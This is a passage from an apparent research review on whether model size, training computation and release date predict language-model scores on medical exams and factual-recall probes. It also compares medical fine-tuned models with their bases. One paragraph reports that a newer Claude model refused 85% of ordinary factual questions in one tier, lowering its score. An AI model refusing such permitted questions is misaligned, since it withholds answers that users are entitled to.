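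A fit to the best score at each size estimates what a model of that size can achieve when its developer does everything well. Unlike a fit to every model, it leaves out the spread below the best scores, where most models fall. Among models with 5B to 10B parameters, the best scored 76.2% and the average was 47.3%. Size alone therefore does not show whether an 8B model would come close to the 10B-to-50B class or get most of the questions wrong.

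The sizes of the largest models are uncertain because six of the commercial models have no published parameter count. Buonocore and colleagues estimated these sizes from technical reports, interviews and the relation between cost and performance. Using performance to estimate size makes any link between the two partly circular. The estimates are also rough. The paper lists GPT-4o mini as having more than 50B active parameters but names it as the best model in the class up to 50B.

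The choice of models also narrowed the spread. After setting some general criteria, the researchers picked the models in each size category with the highest average accuracy on two public leaderboards, one Italian and one medical. This made weak models of every size less likely to be included, so the spread among all models is probably wider than the table shows.

Buonocore and colleagues found no advantage for medical specialisation, but nine of their ten medical models had 8B parameters or fewer, so comparing the medical and general groups largely means comparing small models with large ones. It is fairer to compare models within each size class. Medical models had the best scores up to 1B, where all the scores were very poor, and general models had the best scores in the two classes from 1B to 10B. A better-trained general model could therefore beat a medical one of similar size, but the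 result doesn't show whether medical training improved the models that received it.

### How often the larger model wins

Huang and colleagues' scores make it possible to count how often someone would be right to bet on the larger of two models. This table takes every pair of different sizes among their 29 models:

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Larger model scored higher | Smaller model scored higher |
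|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 40 | 40 (100%) | 0 |
| Different families, at least five times as large | 126 | 100 (79%) | 26 (21%) |
| Different families, less than five times as large | 236 | 135 (57%) | 100 (42%) |

(One pair tied.) Between families, the larger model scored higher only slightly more than half the time when the two models were within a factor of five in size, and about four times in five when the gap was wider. This matches the prediction from scaling laws that a smaller model is most likely to outscore a larger one when the size gap is modest.

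The exact percentages apply only to this exam and this set of models. Traditional Chinese medicine is close to a worst case for predicting accuracy from parameter count, because developers' training data probably differ far more in their coverage of it than of general medicine. The survey also covers only models below 15B parameters, and 17 of the 29 come from one developer. On the four English-language tests, size accounted for about 43% of the variation in accuracy among models with published sizes, but those models range up to 1,600B parameters, and a wider range of sizes tends to raise R².

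The surveys agree much more closely on comparisons within model families. The larger model scored higher in all 40 of Huang and colleagues' pairs and in four of the five single-generation pairs in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, with a tie in the fifth. Win rates rose with size in nine of Warner and colleagues' ten model lines. A buyer who has settled on a developer and a generation can expect the larger model to do better on a medical exam, though the gain may be zero near the top of the scale. Parameter count is much less useful for choosing the developer, particularly among models below about 10B parameters, where developers differ most.

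## Surveys of factual recall and general capability against parameter count

On medical exams, parameter count accounted for 24% of the variation between models in Huang and colleagues' survey and about 43% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's. In surveys of plain factual recall, it accounted for around 90%. These surveys test obscure facts, such as the year a small museum opened, which a model can't work out by reasoning if its weights don't contain them.

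### Obscure facts as a measure of size

Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI released *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* in April 2026 and later revised it. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one piece of that person's work.

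Six reference models determine the tiers. They range from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google has not published. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if Qwen 3 32B answers it correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six models miss.

A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. Across 93 open models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters, a linear fit of score against the logarithm of size has an R² of 0.91. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. The gain is 30 points in tier 4 but 7 in tier 1, where most models already answer correctly, and 2 in tier 7, where few models answer any questions correctly. Accuracy in each tier therefore follows roughly the S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues found for scholarly references. The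 average of seven such curves, spaced out along the size scale, is close to a straight line.

Reasoning at length made little difference, unlike on the medical tests. In 30 comparisons of the same model with and without it, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average.

### How much of the fit comes from the design

Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a stronger reference model missed them and a weaker one got them right, on the grounds that such questions tend to have ambiguous answers. But the same pattern would appear if the weaker model's training text covered the fact better, so the filter also removes evidence against size as a predictor of accuracy. If the dropped questions had no size trend, keeping them would have reduced the gain per tenfold increase in parameter count from about 16 points to between 13 and 14.

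The tiers have a similar bias, since a question enters tier 3 only if a 32B model answered it correctly and a 7B model did not. Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line to the rest and got nearly the same R², 0.907. But when a reference model is left out of the fit, the questions that model helped to select are still in the test.

The bias probably doesn't explain most of the result. Four of the six reference models are Qwen models, so the filter mainly enforces an ordering among one developer's models, and the trend holds across 19 developers. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, didn't go through this filter. Size accounts for 90% of the variation in its published scores, although Li found such scores for only ten models of known size.

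The scoring is a bigger weakness. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reproduced the first version, which subtracted points for wrong answers. Its code stopped any tier's score from falling below zero, contrary to the paper's description. This floor protected small models from most of the penalty, because they guess a lot. Removing it cut R² from 0.92 to 0.82. Removing both the floor and 131 ambiguous or wrongly keyed questions reduced the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

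Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the scoring had been chosen because it gave the highest R² on open models. Choosing the scoring this way inflates the R². The revised version, which supplies the figures above, does not penalize wrong answers, so this choice no longer arises. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

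The 93 models also exclude some that refused too many questions or had lost recall in later training. In a separate fit to 100 open models with known release dates, size alone gave an R² of 0.82. The R² for the whole field is probably between 0.8 and 0.9, still about twice that for the four English medical tests.

Even with an R² of 0.91, the 90% prediction interval is about 3.2-fold in either direction, so an estimate of 100B parameters is compatible with anything from 31B to 320B. In accuracy, this is about 8 points above or below the fitted line.

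Some of the errors in predicting scores from size vary by developer. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B scored like models about four times their size, while several small Qwen models scored like models about a third of their size. If those errors carried over to a Llama and a Qwen of equal size, the Llama would score 15 to 18 points higher, about as much as a tenfold increase in size would add. On the medical exams, however, the models that did unusually well for their size were Qwen models, so a developer's advantage in one kind of knowledge evidently doesn't always extend to another.

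Refusals can also lower scores, because they count as wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In tier 5, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Anthropic probably trained the newer model to be more cautious, so its lower score doesn't show that it has fewer parameters or knows less.

### Total parameters, and which facts get stored

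For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters gave an R² of 0.67 and active parameters 0.41. Total parameters also did better on the medical tests. The gap in R² may overstate the difference, because nearly all the active counts in the first version of the study were between 10B and 40B, and a narrow range lowers R². Sturb and LawrenceC therefore prefer to compare the typical error in predicted size. On that measure, total parameters were still slightly better in the first version, with a typical error of a factor of 1.49, compared with 1.69 for active parameters.

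Size affects how many facts a model can hold, while the training text largely determines which ones. Li compared models' recall of institutions and places with the number of Wikipedia language editions covering each. Recall of founding years was about 20 points higher for journals than this measure of fame would predict, and 31 points lower for towns and other places. Reference lists constantly pair journals with dates, whereas a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its own article. For 78 questions with page-view data, views of the English article had a correlation of 0.77 with recall, compared with 0.50 for the number of language editions across the full set. This agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' results based on document counts.

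### Estimating size from memorised books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests models on 37 popular texts that almost every web crawl contains many times, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The test gives a model a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens and checks whether it produces the next word, using six fragment lengths and 100 random positions for each length. Four recent, obscure texts provide a baseline for how well the model guesses words it has not memorised.

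The results for each model form a list of 444 numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average along which the models differ most, reduces the list to a single index z. Nikolić then fitted this formula to 19 dense models of 8B to 405B:

size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

The fit has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić held out each model in turn and estimated its size from the other 18, every estimate was within a factor of two. These estimates were more accurate than those from the probes, but they covered fewer models and a much narrower range of sizes. Some of the 19 models are also closely related, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, so holding out one can leave a near-copy of it in the fit.

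Nikolić chose famous texts so that all the models would have seen them about equally often. With coverage roughly constant, size predicts recall well, as the scaling laws imply it should. For a specialised exam, coverage may differ between models.

The formula works poorly for mixture-of-experts models. It underestimated the size of 15 of the 16 tested. For example, it put Mistral Large 3 at 286B parameters, between the model's 41B active and 675B total, so neither count alone describes how much the model memorised. For these models Nikolić reports only lower bounds, which ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

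The two methods can give very different estimates of a closed model's undisclosed parameter count. Nikolić's formula puts GPT-4.1 at 122 billion parameters, while the probes put it at 2.2 trillion, 18 times as many. These estimates don't strictly conflict, because Nikolić allows that closed models may be mixtures of experts and treats the figure as a minimum.

### The Densing Law

Other evidence suggests the link between size and benchmark scores weakens quickly over time. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, reported that the parameter count needed for a given score halves about every three months. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the number of parameters a model from their own reference series would need to get the same score.

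They estimated it in two steps:

1. They trained small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted the loss on correct benchmark answers to model size N and training tokens D, using L = aN^−α + bD^−β.
2. They used larger, fully trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a benchmark score.

Reversing the steps converts a score into a loss and the loss into a parameter count, assuming the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens. For example, Gemma 2 9B has a density of about 3, so it scores like a reference model with about 27 billion parameters.

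Xiao and colleagues measured the density of 29 open base models (models before any fine-tuning) on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Density was below 0.1 for the first Llama, released in February 2023, and about 3 for the best models of 2024. A line fitted to the models that set new density records shows density doubling every 95 days, with an R² of 0.91. At that rate, matching a 70B model would take about 5B parameters after one year and 0.3B after two.

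Part of the increase in density comes from longer training. Under the scaling law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as a 23B model trained on 1 trillion, so its density would be 2.9 even if the text and training method had not improved. The same calculation gives the first Llama, trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, a density slightly above 1, but the measured value was less than a tenth of that. Token counts therefore explain roughly a threefold rise out of thirtyfold. Xiao and colleagues credit both better data and more of it, and they concede that exam-like material in pretraining text may distort the measurements.

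The three-month halving rate is probably too fast as a general rule. It describes only record-setting models, and Sturb and LawrenceC object that it is based on tiny in-house reference models and doesn't control for obvious confounders. Li describes a 7B model from 2026 as matching a 70B model from 2023 on MMLU, a tenfold reduction in parameters over three years, or a halving about every 11 months.

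### Testing for the same trend in rare facts

If the Densing Law held for obscure facts, newer models would recall more of them than older models of the same size. Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, with the formula:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(size) + β₂ × months

If density doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. The estimated increase was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the test on the first version, allowing for differences between developers and model families, and also found no sign of the predicted trend. This result held up much better than the size estimates for closed models.

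The data do not rule out a slow improvement. At the top of the interval, a gain of 0.33 points a month would halve the parameters needed about every 14 months. Refusals could also hide some improvement, since newer models that refuse more often score lower for the same knowledge. The test also measures the average model, whereas the Densing Law concerns the best model at each date. However, the data do rule out anything close to a three-month halving for the average model's recall of these facts.

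### Skills, facts and a medical exam

Li reconciles the two findings by dividing what a model learns into skills and facts. A skill such as arithmetic or following an argument applies to many questions, and better training can fit it into fewer weights. The model has to store each fact, such as a founding year, separately. Even after narrowing the year to about 500 possibilities, it still needs about 9 bits to record the right one.

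The division fits the way other tests behave. Li collected published scores for open models and estimated how much they rose each month at a fixed size:

| Test | Models | R² against size | Change per month at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 |
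| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the less accurately parameter count predicts the score and the faster scores rise among models of a given size. The samples are small, and the scores come from developers, who choose which results to publish. Nobody has directly measured which weights hold skills and which hold facts, so the idea that different weights hold them is an explanation of this pattern that needs other support.

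Even if facts can't be compressed, a storage limit matters only to a model that is close to full, and ordinary models may hold much less than the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. A developer could therefore improve recall at a fixed size by choosing better training text. The flat trend suggests that developers have not done this for obscure museums and little-cited researchers, perhaps because few customers ask about them. Developers have more reason to do it for medicine.

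MedQA would fall towards the reasoning end of the table, probably near MMLU-Pro. Its questions mostly require textbook facts that even a small model can store, so much of the remaining difficulty is applying them to a patient. Qwen 3.5 9B scores 24.4 points higher on MedQA than Llama 3.1 8B, a model of nearly the same size that Meta released 20 months earlier. That gain of 1.2 points a month is between the rates for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond and far from the rate for obscure facts, though it comes from only one pair of models, by different developers.

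The division also fits the results for Qwen 3.5 9B and Mistral Large 3. Qwen, the smaller model, scored higher on MedQA but lower on MedMCQA's short factual questions.

Model size did not predict scores well on Huang and colleagues' traditional Chinese medicine exam, even though the exam mostly tested recall. The likely reason is coverage. The probes mostly ask about things that appear in any large English-language crawl, and Nikolić's books appear in nearly all such crawls, but Chinese medical texts do not. Size predicts factual recall well when models have had similar exposure to the facts, which is not the case for an exam in a thinly covered specialty.

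### Training computation as a predictor

Parameter count does not reflect how long a model was trained. Training computation does, and researchers usually estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, measured in arithmetic operations. Two of the earlier inversions are much less surprising when the models are compared by training computation. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount, and Llama 2 70B, the base of Meditron 70B, used only about 1.2 times as much as Llama 3 8B.

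Differences in training computation don't explain every case in which a smaller model beats a larger one. DeepSeekMath 7B solved more problems than Minerva 540B with less computation. To match Minerva's computation, it would have needed 77 times as many training tokens as Minerva, and it had far fewer than that. Qwen2.5 used more computation than Qwen2 at equal sizes but did worse on traditional Chinese medicine.

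Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, examined 77 base models from 21 families on eight general benchmarks. A single weighted average of the benchmarks captured nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within each family this general score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, with an R² above 0.9:

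general score = θ × log(computation) + ν

Both θ and ν differ between model families. One family may gain more from each tenfold increase in computation, or start from a higher level, so predictions based on computation alone can be poor.

One proposed method predicts difficult abilities from a model's scores on ordinary tests, without using its training compute. A formula fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform tasks as an agent. However, the eight benchmarks include no specialised medical exam, and a general score could easily miss an unusual strength in one field.

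Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more control because they trained every model themselves at Apple. Their 130 runs went up to 17B parameters and 350 billion tokens. With 20 training tokens per parameter, accuracy Q followed a simple law, where C is computation and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark:

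−log Q = A/C^α

They first rescaled multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero. They then fitted the law to smaller runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points. A second version, which replaces A/C^α with separate terms for parameters and tokens as in Hoffmann and colleagues' law, predicted held-out runs about as well.

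They also compared this direct method with the usual two-step method, which predicts loss and then converts it into accuracy. The two-step method had relative errors of 6 to 7%, against about 2% for the direct method, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. The Densing Law relies on a two-step method too, but runs it in reverse to estimate effective size from accuracy. Since accuracy changes slowly with size, a small error in accuracy becomes a large error in effective size.

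Krajewski and colleagues got these results with a fixed mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. When they trained on C4 alone, the law still fitted eight general tests, but performance on code and mathematics stayed near chance over a similar range of computation. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a computation law holds only for a given training mixture.

### Release date and differences between developers

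For leading models, release date can predict general ability about as well as computation does. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) found R² values above 0.91 for both predictors, with ability measured by a general benchmark score and by a rating based on head-to-head comparisons of models. Later leading models have usually also had more computation and better methods, so the date stands in for both. It can't explain why Mistral Large 3 beats Ministral 8B, because Mistral AI announced them on the same day.

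Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, predicted the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 from each model's computation, release period and developer. Computation explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer about 14%, and the release period a small share, leaving 47% unexplained. A tenfold increase in computation would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

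The 32% and the higher R² of 0.69 for size in Li's table come from very different samples. Li used 25 models whose developers had published scores. Most of the 809 models are fine-tuned variants that other people made from a few hundred base models. Variants of the same base have nearly the same computation but can score very differently. Among ten major developers' models, computation accounted for about 45%.

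To get the same score, Microsoft needed about a sixtieth of the computation that small developers did, and DeepSeek needed slightly less than half. These multiples are rough, because a small error in the slope for computation changes them a lot. They also reflect everything a developer does differently, including its choice of data. Microsoft trained its Phi models on synthetic text, and the formula leaves out any computation used to generate it.

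Even among models from the same developer, and after accounting for release period, those at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. On the hardest MATH benchmark problems, the difference was 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. If so, a general measure of scale would be least reliable on the specialised tests where developers' efforts differ most.

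At the top of the range, training computation mattered much more. The best score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, while computation grew about 5,000-fold. By their formula, that growth alone could account for the whole improvement. GPT-4.5's computation is an outside estimate because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size or training tokens, but scale was still the main factor when they removed all such estimates. They also left out reasoning models, which lead the field in 2026, because their measure doesn't include computation spent while answering. The result may therefore describe current leaders less well.

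### Forecasts and rules based on one number

A forecast based on model size needs to specify which ability it covers. At the Densing Law's rate, a 4B model would match today's best 40B model in about 10 months. At the slower rate implied by Li's MMLU example, it would take three years. For recall of obscure facts, the evidence doesn't support a reliable estimate.

A rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training computation has the same problem, and it gets worse with time. The rule would cover most of the leading models, because these have generally used far more computation than others. But abilities that once required that much computation soon appear in models trained with less. The first model in Mertens and colleagues' data to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, used about 10^23.1 operations. NVIDIA's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10^21.4,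 about a fiftieth as many, so a threshold set at the first model's level would have missed it.

The fiftyfold saving in computation may be overstated. For a 4B model, 10^21.4 operations corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens. NVIDIA makes its Minitron models by cutting down larger ones and retraining them, so the count apparently excludes the computation used to train the parent model. A rule based on computation would have to specify whether to include it. Otherwise a developer could train one large model and derive many capable small ones that each fall below the threshold.

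Parameter thresholds are harder to defend. Llama 2 70B would count as nearly nine times as significant as Llama 3 8B, and a regulator would have to decide whether Mistral Large 3 has 675B or 41B parameters for this purpose. If a developer didn't disclose a model's size, outside estimates couldn't establish it, since those for GPT-4.1 differ by a factor of 18.

Thresholds on size or computation don't account for the training mixture, which matters when judging ability in one field. Krajewski and colleagues' two sets of models would fall on the same side of any such threshold, although only one set could write working code. A rule about medical advice or programming would work better if it required direct tests of those abilities and used computation only to decide which models to test first.

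## Experiments that change the domain data and hold the model fixed

Krajewski and colleagues measured the effect of the training mixture by training new models from scratch. It takes less compute to copy a finished model (the base model), train the copy further on domain text, and give both models the same exam. Both have the same architecture and number of parameters, so any difference in their scores must come from the extra training and not from size.

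However, the extra training can raise a score without adding medical knowledge. The copy was trained with more computation than its base, and more training on almost any text might have helped. Ruling this out requires training a second copy for equally long on general text, which most researchers don't do.

The copy may also have practised answering exam questions. In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted questions from MedQA and MedMCQA by specialty and fine-tuned eight models on one specialty at a time. If the models were learning medical facts from the questions, training on cardiology should have helped most with cardiology. Often it didn't, and in one case training on neurology produced the best cardiology score. Yan and colleagues suggest that most of the gain came from a general shift towards medicine. Each specialty's test set had only 74 to 102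 different questions, which gives a standard error of about five points, so chance could account for much of the ranking. This is still a reason not to treat every gain from medical training as new knowledge.

Another unknown is how much medical text the base model had already seen. Datasets commonly used to train general models, such as the Pile and S2ORC, include PubMed papers, and Meditron's developers also took their PubMed articles from S2ORC. A base model that has already learned from those papers will gain little from more training on them. A tie between a medical model and its base therefore shows only that more of this text didn't help, and medical text may still matter.

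### Ten medical models and their bases

Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical language models, with 7B to 70B parameters, with their base models. They used 13 sets of exam-style questions, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, and eight sets based on hospital notes. They left three models from the Med42 series out of the exam comparison because those models had trained on the exam sets' training questions.

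They chose the prompt for each model separately because small changes in layout can alter a score. For each model and question set, they tried up to 11 layouts with 10 sets of three worked examples and kept the combination that scored highest on up to 500 validation questions. The best layouts could differ trivially. On one question set, Clinical Camel 70B did best with asterisks around the word "Question", while its base model, Llama 2 70B, did best with number signs in front of it.

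They then tested whether each difference could be due to chance. They redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times, calculated the difference in accuracy each time, and counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of these differences excluded zero. Everything else was a tie. These are the results for the medical models:

| Questions | Condition | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
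| Exam-style | No worked examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Exam-style | Three worked examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Exam-style | After fine-tuning both models | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| Hospital notes | No worked examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Hospital notes | Three worked examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Hospital notes | After fine-tuning both models | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, covered seven of the ten models and only exam-style questions. With three worked examples, it reported 12.1% wins, 49.8% ties and 38.2% losses, almost the same as the later version. The figures in the later abstract, 26.7% wins, 16.7% ties and 56.7% losses, are for hospital notes, so the two abstracts don't conflict.

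Converting the percentages for exam-style questions into numbers of question sets shows where the wins and losses came from:

| Medical model | Base | Three examples: wins, ties, losses | Fine-tuned: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4, 9, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Meditron 70B | Llama 2 70B | 0, 9, 4 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B | 0, 7, 4 | 0, 2, 0 |
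| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 8B | 1, 8, 4 | 1, 3, 0 |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0, 3, 10 | 3, 1, 0 |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6, 7, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| BioMedGPT 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0, 1, 12 | 3, 1, 0 |

Two 7B models, Meditron and BioMedGPT, account for 22 of the 34 losses. Without them, the medical models won 11 comparisons, tied 40 and lost 12. Meditron and BioMedGPT both did well after fine-tuning, so they had probably not lost their medical knowledge.

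The scoring explains part of this. A model had to write an answer that matched the correct option exactly, so a garbled or ambiguous response counted as wrong. In tests without worked examples, when Jeong and colleagues made each model pick an option letter, losses fell from 34.8% to 14.6% and wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. Medical training had made some models worse at producing a usable answer, but on average it had little effect on their ability to recognise the right one.

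The ties are weak evidence that the models perform equally, because nine of the 13 exam-style sets are single MMLU subjects with only 100 to 310 questions. Even on the larger of these, a medical model would typically need a lead of five or six points to count as a win. The fine-tuning comparison used only the four bigger sets, which have 500 to 4,183 questions, and their size probably contributed to the higher share of wins. After fine-tuning, medical training raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, equivalent to about 20 of MedQA's 1,273 questions.

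The models built on Llama 2 won 9 of their 14 fine-tuned comparisons, while those built on Llama 3 won 3 of 8. There are few comparisons, but the results fit the prediction that extra medical text helps less when the base model has already seen more of it. Llama 3's training corpus was more than seven times as large as Llama 2's.

The results on hospital notes were different. Without worked examples, Clinical Camel beat its base on seven of the eight sets, by around 20 points on some. Three worked examples were short enough to use on only three sets, and with them Clinical Camel won none and lost two. Its base had never been trained to follow instructions, and the examples showed it what an answer should look like. Most of Clinical Camel's apparent advantage therefore came from practice with the answer format. After fine-tuning, nine in ten comparisons on notes were ties. Most of the ten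 models had trained mainly on PubMed papers, whereas Lehman and colleagues had found clearer gains on this kind of task by training on notes.

Jeong and colleagues also showed how developers could have reached more favourable conclusions. When the researchers chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any lead as a win, the medical models' share of wins on exam questions rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. In their own papers, none of the developers had both chosen prompts separately for each model and tested for significance.

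The researchers only had the resources to fine-tune adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the language models. Full fine-tuning might have given different gains. They also tested two medical models that read images, and these tied with their base models in more than 80% of the comparisons that used three worked examples.

### Newer clinical cases

Developers of medical models often trained on MedQA's practice questions. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, therefore looked for questions that the medical models had probably not trained on. They used 347 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), all multiple-choice:

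| Medical model | General model | NEJM: medical, general (%) | JAMA: medical, general (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 30.0, 64.3 | 17.9, 57.1 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 74.1, 74.6 | 66.4, 65.0 |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 37.2, 46.4 | 27.9, 52.1 |
| JSL-MedMNX 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 46.7, 46.4 | 53.6, 52.1 |
| Med42 70B | Llama 2 70B Chat | 56.5, 43.5 | 52.9, 45.7 |
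| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B Chat | 38.9, 43.5 | 49.3, 45.7 |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.9, 26.8 | 12.9, 44.3 |

The medical models scored far lower in three of the seven pairs, about the same in three, and higher in one. Differences in medical knowledge alone cannot explain such large losses. Meditron 7B scored 4.9%, which is lower than guessing would give even with ten options, and Dorfner and colleagues had to rearrange its prompt before it produced comprehensible output.

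Several of the general models in this table are not the ones from which the medical models were built. OpenBioLLM 8B and Meditron 7B started from versions of Llama that Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, but Dorfner and colleagues compared them with the instruction-trained versions. They also compared BioMistral with version 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, although it was built from version 0.1. This difference matters because BioMistral was the only medical model that consistently beat its true base in Jeong and colleagues' tests. The Dorfner results are useful to someone choosing between two models, but they overstate the harm done by medical training.

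The results contain some evidence that the training damaged general skills. OpenBioLLM 70B tied with Llama 3 70B Instruct, its actual base, on the clinical cases. But it scored 62.9% against the base's 91.7% at recognising when a patient's record didn't contain the information asked for. It also scored 7.4 out of 100 for exact matches when assigning diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, while the base scored 19.7. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that a larger model forgets less because the same amount of new text changes its weights less, but they didn't test this.

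The change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 had a bigger effect than most of the medical training. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 20.8 points higher on the NEJM cases than Llama 2 70B Chat, a model almost nine times its size. It also beat Med42 70B, the most successful medical model built on Llama 2, by 7.8 points. On the medical leaderboard, Llama 3 8B scored higher than Meditron 70B.

### Gemma and MedGemma

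Medical training gave better results in Google's MedGemma models, the 4B and 27B medical versions of the general-purpose Gemma 3 family.

Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B on all 1,273 MedQA test questions, with and without retrieval. Retrieval means searching a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adding them to the prompt. It supplies domain text without changing the model's weights, so the experiment compares two ways of giving a 4B model the same kind of knowledge:

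| Model | Question only (%) | With retrieved passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3 | 51.4 |

Medical training added 6.8 points. MedGemma was right on 231 questions that Gemma got wrong, and the reverse was true for 144. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. Retrieval made no significant difference to either model.

Buskila used the same prompt wording and other settings for both models and asked each question three times. Both models ran with their weights rounded to 4 bits, which can lower accuracy by different amounts in different models. Published MedQA scores for MedGemma 4B also conflict, so the gap between the two models is more informative than either score.

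The retrieved passages were explanations attached to MedMCQA's training questions, which are short notes on a different exam. A passage about the right disease is often not enough to determine which treatment a particular patient needs. The result shows that adding loosely related medical text to a prompt is no substitute for training on it, but not that retrieval is useless.

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, tested both sizes of MedGemma, their base models and Gemma 3 1B on MIRAGE, a larger collection of 7,663 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and two other sources. The models saw no supporting documents. In separate conditions, each model named an option directly, reasoned once before answering, or reasoned five times independently and took the most common answer. In a further condition, the researchers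 kept prompting a model to continue until it had written a minimum amount of reasoning.

| Model | Direct answer (%) | Reasoning once (%) | Most common of five (%) | At least 1,024 tokens of reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.3 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2 | 46.6 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.3 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 66.8 |
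| MedGemma 27B | 59.9 | 61.7 | 76.9 | 80.1 |

Medical training raised the 27B model's score by 4.6 points with direct answers and by 15.7 points when scoring used the most common answer from five attempts. For the 4B model, the gains were 3.1 and 7.5 points. Taking the most common answer helps when a model reaches the correct answer more often than any single wrong one, even if each attempt is unreliable. This may have been true of the larger medical model. If so, a test with direct answers would miss much of what it had learned.

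The 15.7-point gain is the largest of the eight that Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula measured at 27B. The smallest was −4.0 points, when they required at least 128 tokens of reasoning. An ordinary response is about that long, so this condition should have been close to the one with a single round of reasoning, in which MedGemma led by 3.3 points. The stated margin of error, 1.2 points for each score, evidently doesn't cover the effect of small changes in procedure.

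### When a small medical model matches a larger one

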